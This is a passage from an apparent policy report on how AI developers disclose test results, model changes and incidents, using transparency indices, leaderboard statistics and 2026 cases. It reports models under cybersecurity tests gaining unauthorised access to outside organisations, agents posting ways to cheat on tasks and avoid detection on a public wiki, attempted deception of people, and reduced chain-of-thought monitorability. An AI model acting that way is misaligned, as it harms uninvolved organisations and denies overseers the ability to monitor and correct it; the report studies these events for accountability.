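| Developer | When the alias changed and how its own tests came out | A warning helps customers prepare, but admitting losses helps rivals | Public log of the version behind each alias, including results that got worse |
| Host | Which version ran, and with what settings | A warning saves customers trouble but may prompt complaints | Server log of the version and settings |
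| Application builder | That answers had become milder, if it repeated its tests | A warning limits harm and later claims but could cost it the contract | Test results from before and after, and the version used for each questionnaire |
| Hospital | That fewer patients were reporting severe pain | A report may get the fault fixed but could support a lawsuit | Monthly counts of severe cases, and incident reports |
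| Patient | That her appointment came too late | She wants better care but cannot see the cause | Her recorded answers and any complaint |

No single record would be enough here. The developer's log would give the date of the change and the hospital's counts would show its effect, but someone would have to compare the two.

Public records often lack even the date. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers they studied offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently meant. None gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the developer's published evaluation. Six had terms of service that might discourage independent testing. One researcher scored the developers and another checked the evidence, using only information available to outsiders. The findings show that an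 unannounced change would be hard to detect, but not how often such changes happen.

The builder could have avoided this switch by requesting a fixed, dated version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends this, along with recording the version with each run. The protection is incomplete because a developer can also change the safety filters around a model and may eventually retire the old version.

### Racing to release

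Competition can make developers less willing to spend time on tests and documents. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a release by a month to finish their safety tests and publish the results. A developer that releases at once takes $50 million in sales from a rival that waits. If both wait or both release at once, neither takes sales from the other. Whatever the rival does, waiting leaves a developer $50 million worse off than releasing at once, so waiting is profitable only if the published results bring in more than $50 million. Both developers might prefer that everybody wait, but neither can make that happen alone.

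Competitive pressure continues after release. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside testers access to reassess the risks. A developer that paused for a new assessment with each update would give its rivals another chance to get ahead.

Disclosing more about how developers use unreleased models for AI research could speed up the AI race. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges this risk but judges it minimal because regulators and other outsiders would gain better oversight. That judgment is more plausible for confidential reports to a regulator than for public reports, which rivals would also read.

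### What customers can demand

Large customers push developers to disclose more. In 2024 some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they had taken part in the Foundation Model Transparency Index because customers were asking about transparency. Others said they shared much more with customers than they could publish. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, which Wan and colleagues suggest may explain why developers that sell mainly to businesses tend to disclose more.

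Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that purchasing rules, investors' checks, audits and insurance can all reward safer AI. They mention that some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep sales up. These indemnities resemble the warranties that Grossman expected good sellers to offer.

American local governments have tested whether customer demand can get AI vendors to disclose information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete a form with 23 open questions. In practice, vendors must submit the form to join the coalition, but they decide how much to write. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and found that 22 gave little or no relevant information about training data. Performance results were missing from 21, although 18 of those mentioned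 a way of measuring performance. Vendors were better at explaining what their products were for.

The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable public registry, so vendors treated the forms partly as advertisements. They also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain anything they told a government. Vendors that built on another company's model often could not describe its training data. The coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete and left each government to judge whether the answers were accurate. Some buyers wanted little technical detail, and one official said it mattered how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

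This is strong evidence against relying on a standard form, but weaker evidence about what a powerful customer could obtain in private negotiations. Most of the vendors interviewed worked for small firms, while a large hospital group negotiating with a frontier developer could insist on particular test results and notice of every update. One vendor said it had found that sharing more with state and local governments gives a company a better opportunity. Agencies could also respond to a vague answer with further questions.

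A customer has the most influence over what a developer discloses when it can check the developer's answers and switch to a competitor. Few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so a hospital may have little choice of developer. A private reply to one hospital also does not inform its patients or an insurer outside the negotiation. Developers that sell to businesses may still choose not to disclose information publicly. One company declined to take part in the 2025 index because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers.

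Customers also ask mainly about harms they would have to pay for. A hospital has a strong commercial reason to ask how often a model gives patients wrong answers. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, or whether the developer had permission to use its training data. Tomei and colleagues favour market pressure but do not claim that it can protect society's interests on its own. Wan and colleagues do not expect current market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects where it is weakest. Market demand alone is much more likely to produce honest reports about whether a product suits its buyer than about whether it harms anyone else.

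## What developers' own reports contain and leave out

Researchers can test part of that prediction by counting what is missing from the information developers publish. A team from Stanford and other universities has done this since 2023 through the Foundation Model Transparency Index, using 100 yes-or-no questions about each company.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Each question, or indicator, is worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. For example, a developer earns one point for disclosing how much energy the final training run used, and another for testing the model for risks before release and publishing the results when the model is released.

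Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies for that edition, each on one flagship model. Two team members marked every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores. On average, each company clarified or corrected about 19 answers, which raised its score by nearly 10 points.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The best-known developers came lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. (The paper also prints 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit its average.)

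The drop from 58 to 41 does not mean that developers disclosed a third less, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed exactly the same. The team also made some indicators stricter. For example, a developer used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and none of them scored above 32. The other nine averaged 49, only five or six points less than they had in 2024, but some of their individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

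Some developers withdrew information, regardless of how the questions were worded. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) but later stopped giving a figure. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

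For six companies that did not submit reports, including Anthropic and xAI, Wan and colleagues compiled the information themselves. Those companies scored about half as much on average as the ones that wrote their own reports. The gap may exist because a company can supply facts that no outsider could find, but companies that decline to report may also be more secretive in general. The team also ran an AI agent alongside its own search, and the agent found relevant information that the people had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company. A lost point can therefore mean that the developer published the information where few readers would look.

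No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an October study of what developers disclose about training from one release to the next, still used 24 of the 2025 indicators. The 2025 scores cover models that the companies and the team chose in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they predate the system cards discussed earlier.

The index also measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is accurate. IBM earned a point for stating what its model cost to build, and would have earned the same point for a wrong figure that nobody challenged. A company can even earn a point by saying that it lacks certain information and naming the party that has it.

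A total score can also mislead a reader who cares about one subject, such as an insurer interested in risk. Writer's total is twice OpenAI's, but OpenAI satisfied 60% of the indicators on risk and Writer 40%.

Scores depend on the questions asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The average was 64.1%. Two OpenAI models that anyone can download each scored 31 points out of 42, or 74%, although the company had scored 35% on the index with a different model.

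### Results without the means to check them

Developers publish test results much more readily than the materials someone would need to check them. Wan and colleagues found the following among the 13 companies:

| What the developer disclosed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards worked | 3 |
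| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and capability-test questions | 0 |

The gap between the first two rows is what developers' incentives would predict.

The last row affects how meaningful all the capability scores are. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. If it does, a model's score may reflect memory more than ability. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Outsiders can hardly work this out alone, because developers disclose less about training data than about any other subject.

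Training on questions similar to those in a test can also raise a model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model further on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on AI answers, and tested it on ArenaHard, which uses the same kind of questions. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. A hospital that chose a model by its ArenaHard score could therefore be paying for an improvement that might not carry over to the hospital's own work.

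Many developers now admit when they are withholding information. Amazon did so for 33 of the 100 indicators and Google for 30. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google gave a more specific reason for withholding exact figures on computing power, arguing that rivals or attackers could combine them with other details to work out how it builds its models.

These refusals are less informative than an answer would be, but less misleading than silence. Google's reply shows that it has the figures and has chosen to withhold them, so readers cannot mistake it for one of Dye's sellers who have no information to disclose.

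### Harms to people outside the sale

Developers report little about harms that their customers do not bear. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of the workers who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 for no mention of a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

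Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the two samples. They included developers' reports regardless of content, so a report with nothing on bias scored 0. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a search for bias would not have turned up studies that didn't cover it. The figures are good evidence that developers often leave these subjects out, but weaker evidence that a developer who does test for bias describes the test worse than an academic would.

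Developers have also become less open about some of these subjects. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged only 0.18 on environmental impact, but their average of 1.09 on bias was the highest since early 2023.

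The researchers interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they do not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others blamed a lack of good tests, particularly for privacy and working conditions. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but a lack of methods probably does not explain the missing environmental figures, because developers used to publish them.

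Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone who can use a model can test its answers for bias, but only the developer and its contractors know what they paid the people who labelled the data. Just 8% of developers' reports included any information about this pay.

Documentation can also be of little use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had some safety information. This was often just a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how anyone had tested the model.

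The most popular models were no better documented than the rest. If users avoided poorly documented models, as the unraveling argument predicts, the popular ones should have been better documented. But the researchers measured documentation by counting safety-related words, which is a crude method.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 providers to examine what happens after models are released. It found the most progress in sharing information about how people use models, where the leading providers had made "significant" progress. In reporting incidents and breaches of their policies, the leading providers had made only "moderate" progress and the others "limited" progress. The public now knows more than ever about AI use and its possible effects on jobs, but still does not know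 how often harms and serious incidents occur, including incidents like those during developers' own tests in 2026.

Some of the missing information may be in private reports. Partnership on AI notes that developers increasingly report privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws. This could help the regulator without informing the hospital or the insurer.

### Unfavourable results that developers publish

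Developers sometimes publish bad news about their models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that current models produce before they answer. A person or another AI system may be able to spot a model's harmful plan by reading this reasoning, but only if the text is readable and reflects what the model is really doing.

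Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of information:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and the relevant parts of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects the model's actual computation
- how much harmful behaviour gets past a monitor that reads it
- how much better that monitor does than one that sees only the model's actions

All three companies fully disclosed the last item and partly disclosed the other four. A "partial" mark typically meant that the company had tested only one area, had put the result in a separate research paper, or had given a summary instead of the data. The companies define and measure these items differently, so a reader cannot rank their models. The two researchers based the marks on public documents up to mid-October 2026 and their own judgment.

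In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The admission drew critical press coverage and questions from a US senator. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though the model's reasoning was still legible. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than an earlier model at controlling what appears in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions.

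A developer that published only flattering results would have withheld all of this, since few outsiders could have measured it. These disclosures are some of the best evidence for trusting developers, but they are incomplete. Readers learned that monitoring had become harder, but not for certain why. Press reports suggested that a new design lets GPT-6 Astra do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Readers also cannot tell how many other unfavourable results the three companies decided not to publish.

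### Publishing the best of many scores

Selective disclosure can inflate a score even if every test is fair and every published number is accurate. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the voting website, see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Each score is partly luck because it is based on a limited number of votes.

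Singh and colleagues found that some developers could enter several versions of a model privately and publish a score for only one. In data they collected from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Over the whole period, they counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Suppose that a developer enters 27 versions that are equally good, each with a true score of 1,200. Luck moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what the Arena's published margins imply. If the developer enters one version and publishes the result whatever it is, the score will be 1,200 on average. If it enters all 27 and publishes only the highest, the expected score is

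1,200 + 2.0 × 10 = 1,220.

The 2.0 is the average of the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. Any one version has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 1.96 standard deviations above its true level, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. The developer therefore has about an even chance that luck raises its best score by at least 1.96 standard deviations. With two versions, the expected gain is 0.56 standard deviations, or about 6 points, and with ten it is 1.54, or about 15 points.

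A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes against a rival instead of 50%, but even this small lead can change the order on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so luck alone could easily have produced the difference. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained up to four places without improving the model.

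They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Choosing between them is ordinary product development, and users benefit if the developer releases the better one. Only the part of the gap that comes from luck is misleading. The paper's simulations suggest larger gains than the calculation above because they let the versions differ in quality. The simulations are hard to rely on because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

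Arena disputed parts of the study, replying that any developer may test several versions and that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in after release. The arithmetic supports the second point. If a model's first 2,000 votes overstate its score by 20 points, 2,000 fresh votes will cut the error to about 10 points, and 18,000 will cut it to about 2. Arena also promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

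This still leaves a gap in the first days after release, when a new model gets the most attention. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that the operators had not dealt with the main problem, which is that the other scores stay hidden. Those scores would have helped readers judge how reliably a company builds good models.

Most of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and believed the site was treating it unfairly. They disclosed this, and the effect of picking the best score does not depend on their data. The effect applies equally to tests that a developer runs in private. Readers could correct for it only if they knew how many versions the developer had tried, which a log of every test would record.

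### Evidence of false statements

None of these studies was designed to detect whether developers were lying. Wan and colleagues recorded whether information was public, and Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether the tests in developers' reports were sound. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard covers disclosure of changes to models after release, warn that a low score is not evidence of misconduct or an intention to deceive.

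To find a false score, someone usually has to repeat the test. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts for their capability tests, so anyone checking another company has to guess at some of the settings. If the result differs, the reason may be those settings, a different version of the model or luck. The two identical models on Chatbot Arena ended up 17 points apart, though nobody had misreported anything. A matching result would confirm the published score but would not show whether the developer left out other results.

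The closest thing to a false score in this evidence also involves Llama 4. In April 2025 one of its models, Maverick, rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. A news story, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, reports that users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. TechCrunch had suggested that this was because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the public one. The votes were real, but they would have misled a customer about the publicly available model. Under a September 2025 policy, the site, then called LMArena, lists only models that are generally available (LMArena, 2025).

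People noticed the Maverick problem because they could try the product themselves, but they cannot check a developer's account of its internal tests this way. Anthropic's June card described a grading change incorrectly, and readers learned of the error because Anthropic corrected it.

The evidence for omission is therefore much stronger than the evidence for falsehood. Anyone can see that a report has no energy figures, but exposing a false claim about an internal test generally takes access to the developer's records. The shortage of known false claims is therefore only slightly reassuring. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system card contains a false claim about such a test, and a 10% chance that outsiders would expose the claim if it were false. If nobody exposes one, the regulator should raise its estimate that the card is accurate from 50% to only about 53%.

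## What the 2026 testing incidents showed about voluntary disclosure

In the summer of 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Developers' internal tests rarely leave traces that outsiders can find, but some of these did, which makes it possible to compare what developers told the public about their own failures with what other people discovered.

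### Who noticed and who told whom

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public notice. Earlier that week, the model-sharing company had caught an AI agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) inside part of its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. It published a timeline on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert had alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI then told Hugging Face and the public.

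Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models could have reached the internet. By 24 July the company had found three incidents, the earliest dating to April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

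The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running its own tests that week. On 28 July its security team spotted unusual data transfers, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including attempts to deceive real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

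Meta followed on 5 August, saying that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Pardesi and Dey in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. In the statement they quote, Meta did not name the company or say when the breach happened.

### How much credit the disclosures deserve

All three developers published damaging facts about themselves. OpenAI did so even though, according to Mission Local, California officials considered the Hugging Face breach below the threshold for a mandatory report. The admission led California's attorney general to announce an investigation and a group of Republican attorneys general from other states to ask OpenAI to preserve its documents.

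Anthropic's admission is the best evidence of candour, because the incidents might well have stayed hidden if it had kept quiet. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing in the months since the earliest incidents.

OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence because Hugging Face already had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and had called in outside forensic specialists. Even a secretive company might have confessed before somebody else named it. Still, OpenAI came forward within about a day of connecting the breach to its model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had also described a separate incident the day before, in which it paused an unreleased model.

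Meta made its statement six days after Anthropic named Irregular, the outside evaluator involved in both companies' incidents. By then anyone could have asked Irregular's other customers whether the same thing had happened to them.

Admitting such an incident can also make the product look good. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) describe a claim that a model hacked a company on its own as both an alarming admission and "a subtle brag".

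The companies' August reports are harder to explain as marketing, because OpenAI disclosed details that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent getting onto the internet against the rules in late May, and that the significance of this was not clear to the people who handled a related fault in early July. It also admitted not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on the tests in question, and said its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

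Anthropic's account also became less favourable to the company. On 30 July it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. The alignment problems it named included the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A customer who read only the July report would have thought better of the models than one who read both.

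The other point in favour of self-reporting is that one disclosure led to another. OpenAI's announcement in effect showed Anthropic what to look for. Anthropic, which says the announcement prompted its search, urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

### Incidents that developers had not noticed

Anthropic took about three months to find the April activity. When it rated the risk "very low" in its June system card, it did not know that its models had already broken into at least one outside organisation, so its report was sincere but incomplete.

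Once Anthropic looked, it needed only two days. Before that, it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Suppose that reviewers check a random 10% of runs and recognise every problem they see. The chance that their sample includes at least one of the six is

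1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

Four of the six runs belonged to one incident and the other two incidents had one run each, so the chance of finding all three is only

(1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.3%.

An outside auditor who randomly sampled the same share of runs would do no better. Searching every run for one kind of behaviour worked because Anthropic knew by then what to look for.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* points out that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. In its first announcement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention that the alert had come three days after Hugging Face's public notice, so readers could have thought OpenAI had detected the activity while it was happening.

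Anthropic's first report contains a similar overstatement. To show how its case differed from OpenAI's, Anthropic wrote that the affected organisations "had not detected the activity", although it was still trying to reach one of the three.

AISI found its problem much sooner, three days after the agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. It had no system for watching these tests as they ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. AISI also conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of giving more capable models access to the internet.

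### A mistake by an outside evaluator

Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for both Anthropic and Meta. In both companies' incidents, a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment gave models internet access they should not have had. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company knew about the problem until July. It acknowledged that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no issues remained open.

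Using an outside evaluator therefore did not prevent the failure, and one evaluator's mistake affected two competing developers. Anthropic calls Irregular a third-party partner, but a company that tests models for their developers is closer to a second party. Irregular also worked with Anthropic on the review that uncovered the incidents, so it was investigating a problem in its own test environment. An evaluator in that position has much the same reasons as a developer to play down what went wrong.

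Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to verify the environment before each evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It says it now follows the same practices.

### The wiki incident

The clearest evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure came in September, when Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed that, from May, OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board where they exchanged ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. OpenAI had not told the public about the episode. A group of researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The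 episode was less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face because DseWiki accepts edits from its users, as Wikipedia does.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June. They found that internet addresses associated with OpenAI visited the site that month and that the agents' posts then fell sharply, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki before its models broke into Hugging Face. But Reuters' sources are anonymous, and the visits do not show who at OpenAI understood what was happening.

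OpenAI initially said that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On 5 September it confirmed the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI said it had considered the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier publications, including the GPT-5.6 system card. This implies that OpenAI already knew about the wiki and had seen no need for a separate report. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately answer a question about why it had waited.

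OpenAI's explanation has some merit, because a developer that published every oddity would bury the important ones. However, the wiki's moderator, who was deleting the agents' pages in June, would have had much more use for a report that agents had taken over part of the site than for a general disclosure that agents sometimes use the internet in unintended ways.

The outside investigation that OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face breach was not designed to uncover this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the period under study to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May, and that OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI was open with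 them within the limits it had set, and when they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back and gave them more.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a procedure for future cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six new reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee may now flag an incident, but the company still decides whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

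Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that OpenAI would have classed the Hugging Face breach as one. The procedure should make small incidents public sooner, but it lets the company take as long as it likes to disclose the worst ones.

### Did the public know only because companies told it?

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (*Fortune*, 8 August) that the public knew about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. If either company had kept quiet, they wrote, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. They concluded that voluntary transparency "is not a safety system". They want Congress to create a system of independent verification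 organizations (IVOs), licensed bodies that would judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Freedman is co-founder and chief executive of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, so he has an interest in both the problem the article describes and the remedy it proposes. That interest is a reason to check the argument against each incident, including the wiki incident, which became public after the article.

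| Incident | What people outside the developer found | What they learned from a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | An AI agent had broken in | The models were OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Nothing, at the two organisations Anthropic reached | That the incidents had happened |
| AISI's tests | AISI found the activity itself, and a member of the public had grown suspicious of one agent's code | Which models were involved |
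| Meta's incident | Anthropic had already disclosed the problem at Irregular | A Meta model had also broken into another company's system |
| Wiki incident | Thousands of edits, with strong signs of a link to OpenAI | OpenAI's confirmation |

The first row shows that the argument is wrong about the breach itself, which Hugging Face detected, announced and reported to law enforcement without any help from OpenAI. Freedman and Hadfield mention that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, but treat this as luck, writing that the system worked only because several organisations "happened to detect" the problem. The argument is mostly right about identifying who was responsible, because Hugging Face could not say whose models were involved. Its forensic specialists or the FBI might have worked that out eventually, but until they did, OpenAI's customers would have had no reason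 to connect the breach with the company.

It fits Anthropic's incidents much better. As far as the evidence shows, nobody outside the company would have learned of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

The wiki incident complicates Freedman and Hadfield's premise but supports their conclusion. A few researchers uncovered it without official powers or access to OpenAI's records, so outside discovery is possible. But even though the agents had left their messages on a public website, more than three months passed before anyone reported them. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that AI companies should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such events.

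Outsiders are much less likely to discover an incident that stays on the developer's own servers. Developers share some such incidents voluntarily. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The report was based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The public can't tell what share of all such cases those 44 represent.

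Licensed verifiers would not automatically close this gap. Irregular set up the environment in which Anthropic's models were tested, and it still missed the problem for months. A verifier that read Anthropic's safety framework and checked a small sample of test runs would probably have missed the incidents too. To find them, it would have needed access to all the logs and a reason to search them. The April activity might have been exposed sooner if the law had required Anthropic to search its logs regularly and report what it found, and if someone had checked that it did the searches.

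## The case for developer reporting backed by law

Even if a law required Anthropic to search its logs regularly, Anthropic would still do the searching. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have largely accepted this arrangement, in which the developer examines its own models and writes its own reports but can face legal penalties for lying or failing to make a required report.

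### Why start with the developer

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what governments would need to find out after the Hugging Face breach. The questions included how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. An outside investigator would have had to start by asking OpenAI for nearly all of the answers.

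The developer can also report sooner. OpenAI came forward within about a day of connecting the breach to its models, whereas METR and Redwood Research could not start work until OpenAI invited them. An outsider has to agree on terms, get access and learn how the company's systems work, which takes too long if a model is breaking into someone's servers.

Some of what a developer knows is dangerous to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that a company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing specific weaknesses. Details of the monitoring that catches bad behaviour are more sensitive, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use them to avoid detection. The paper recommends publishing summaries and giving regulators or trusted outsiders the details in confidence.

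Rules that specify every test in advance also go out of date quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving public bodies the power to check. The report does not consider this enough, and also calls for stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reports. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so some readers may discount its trust in companies a little.

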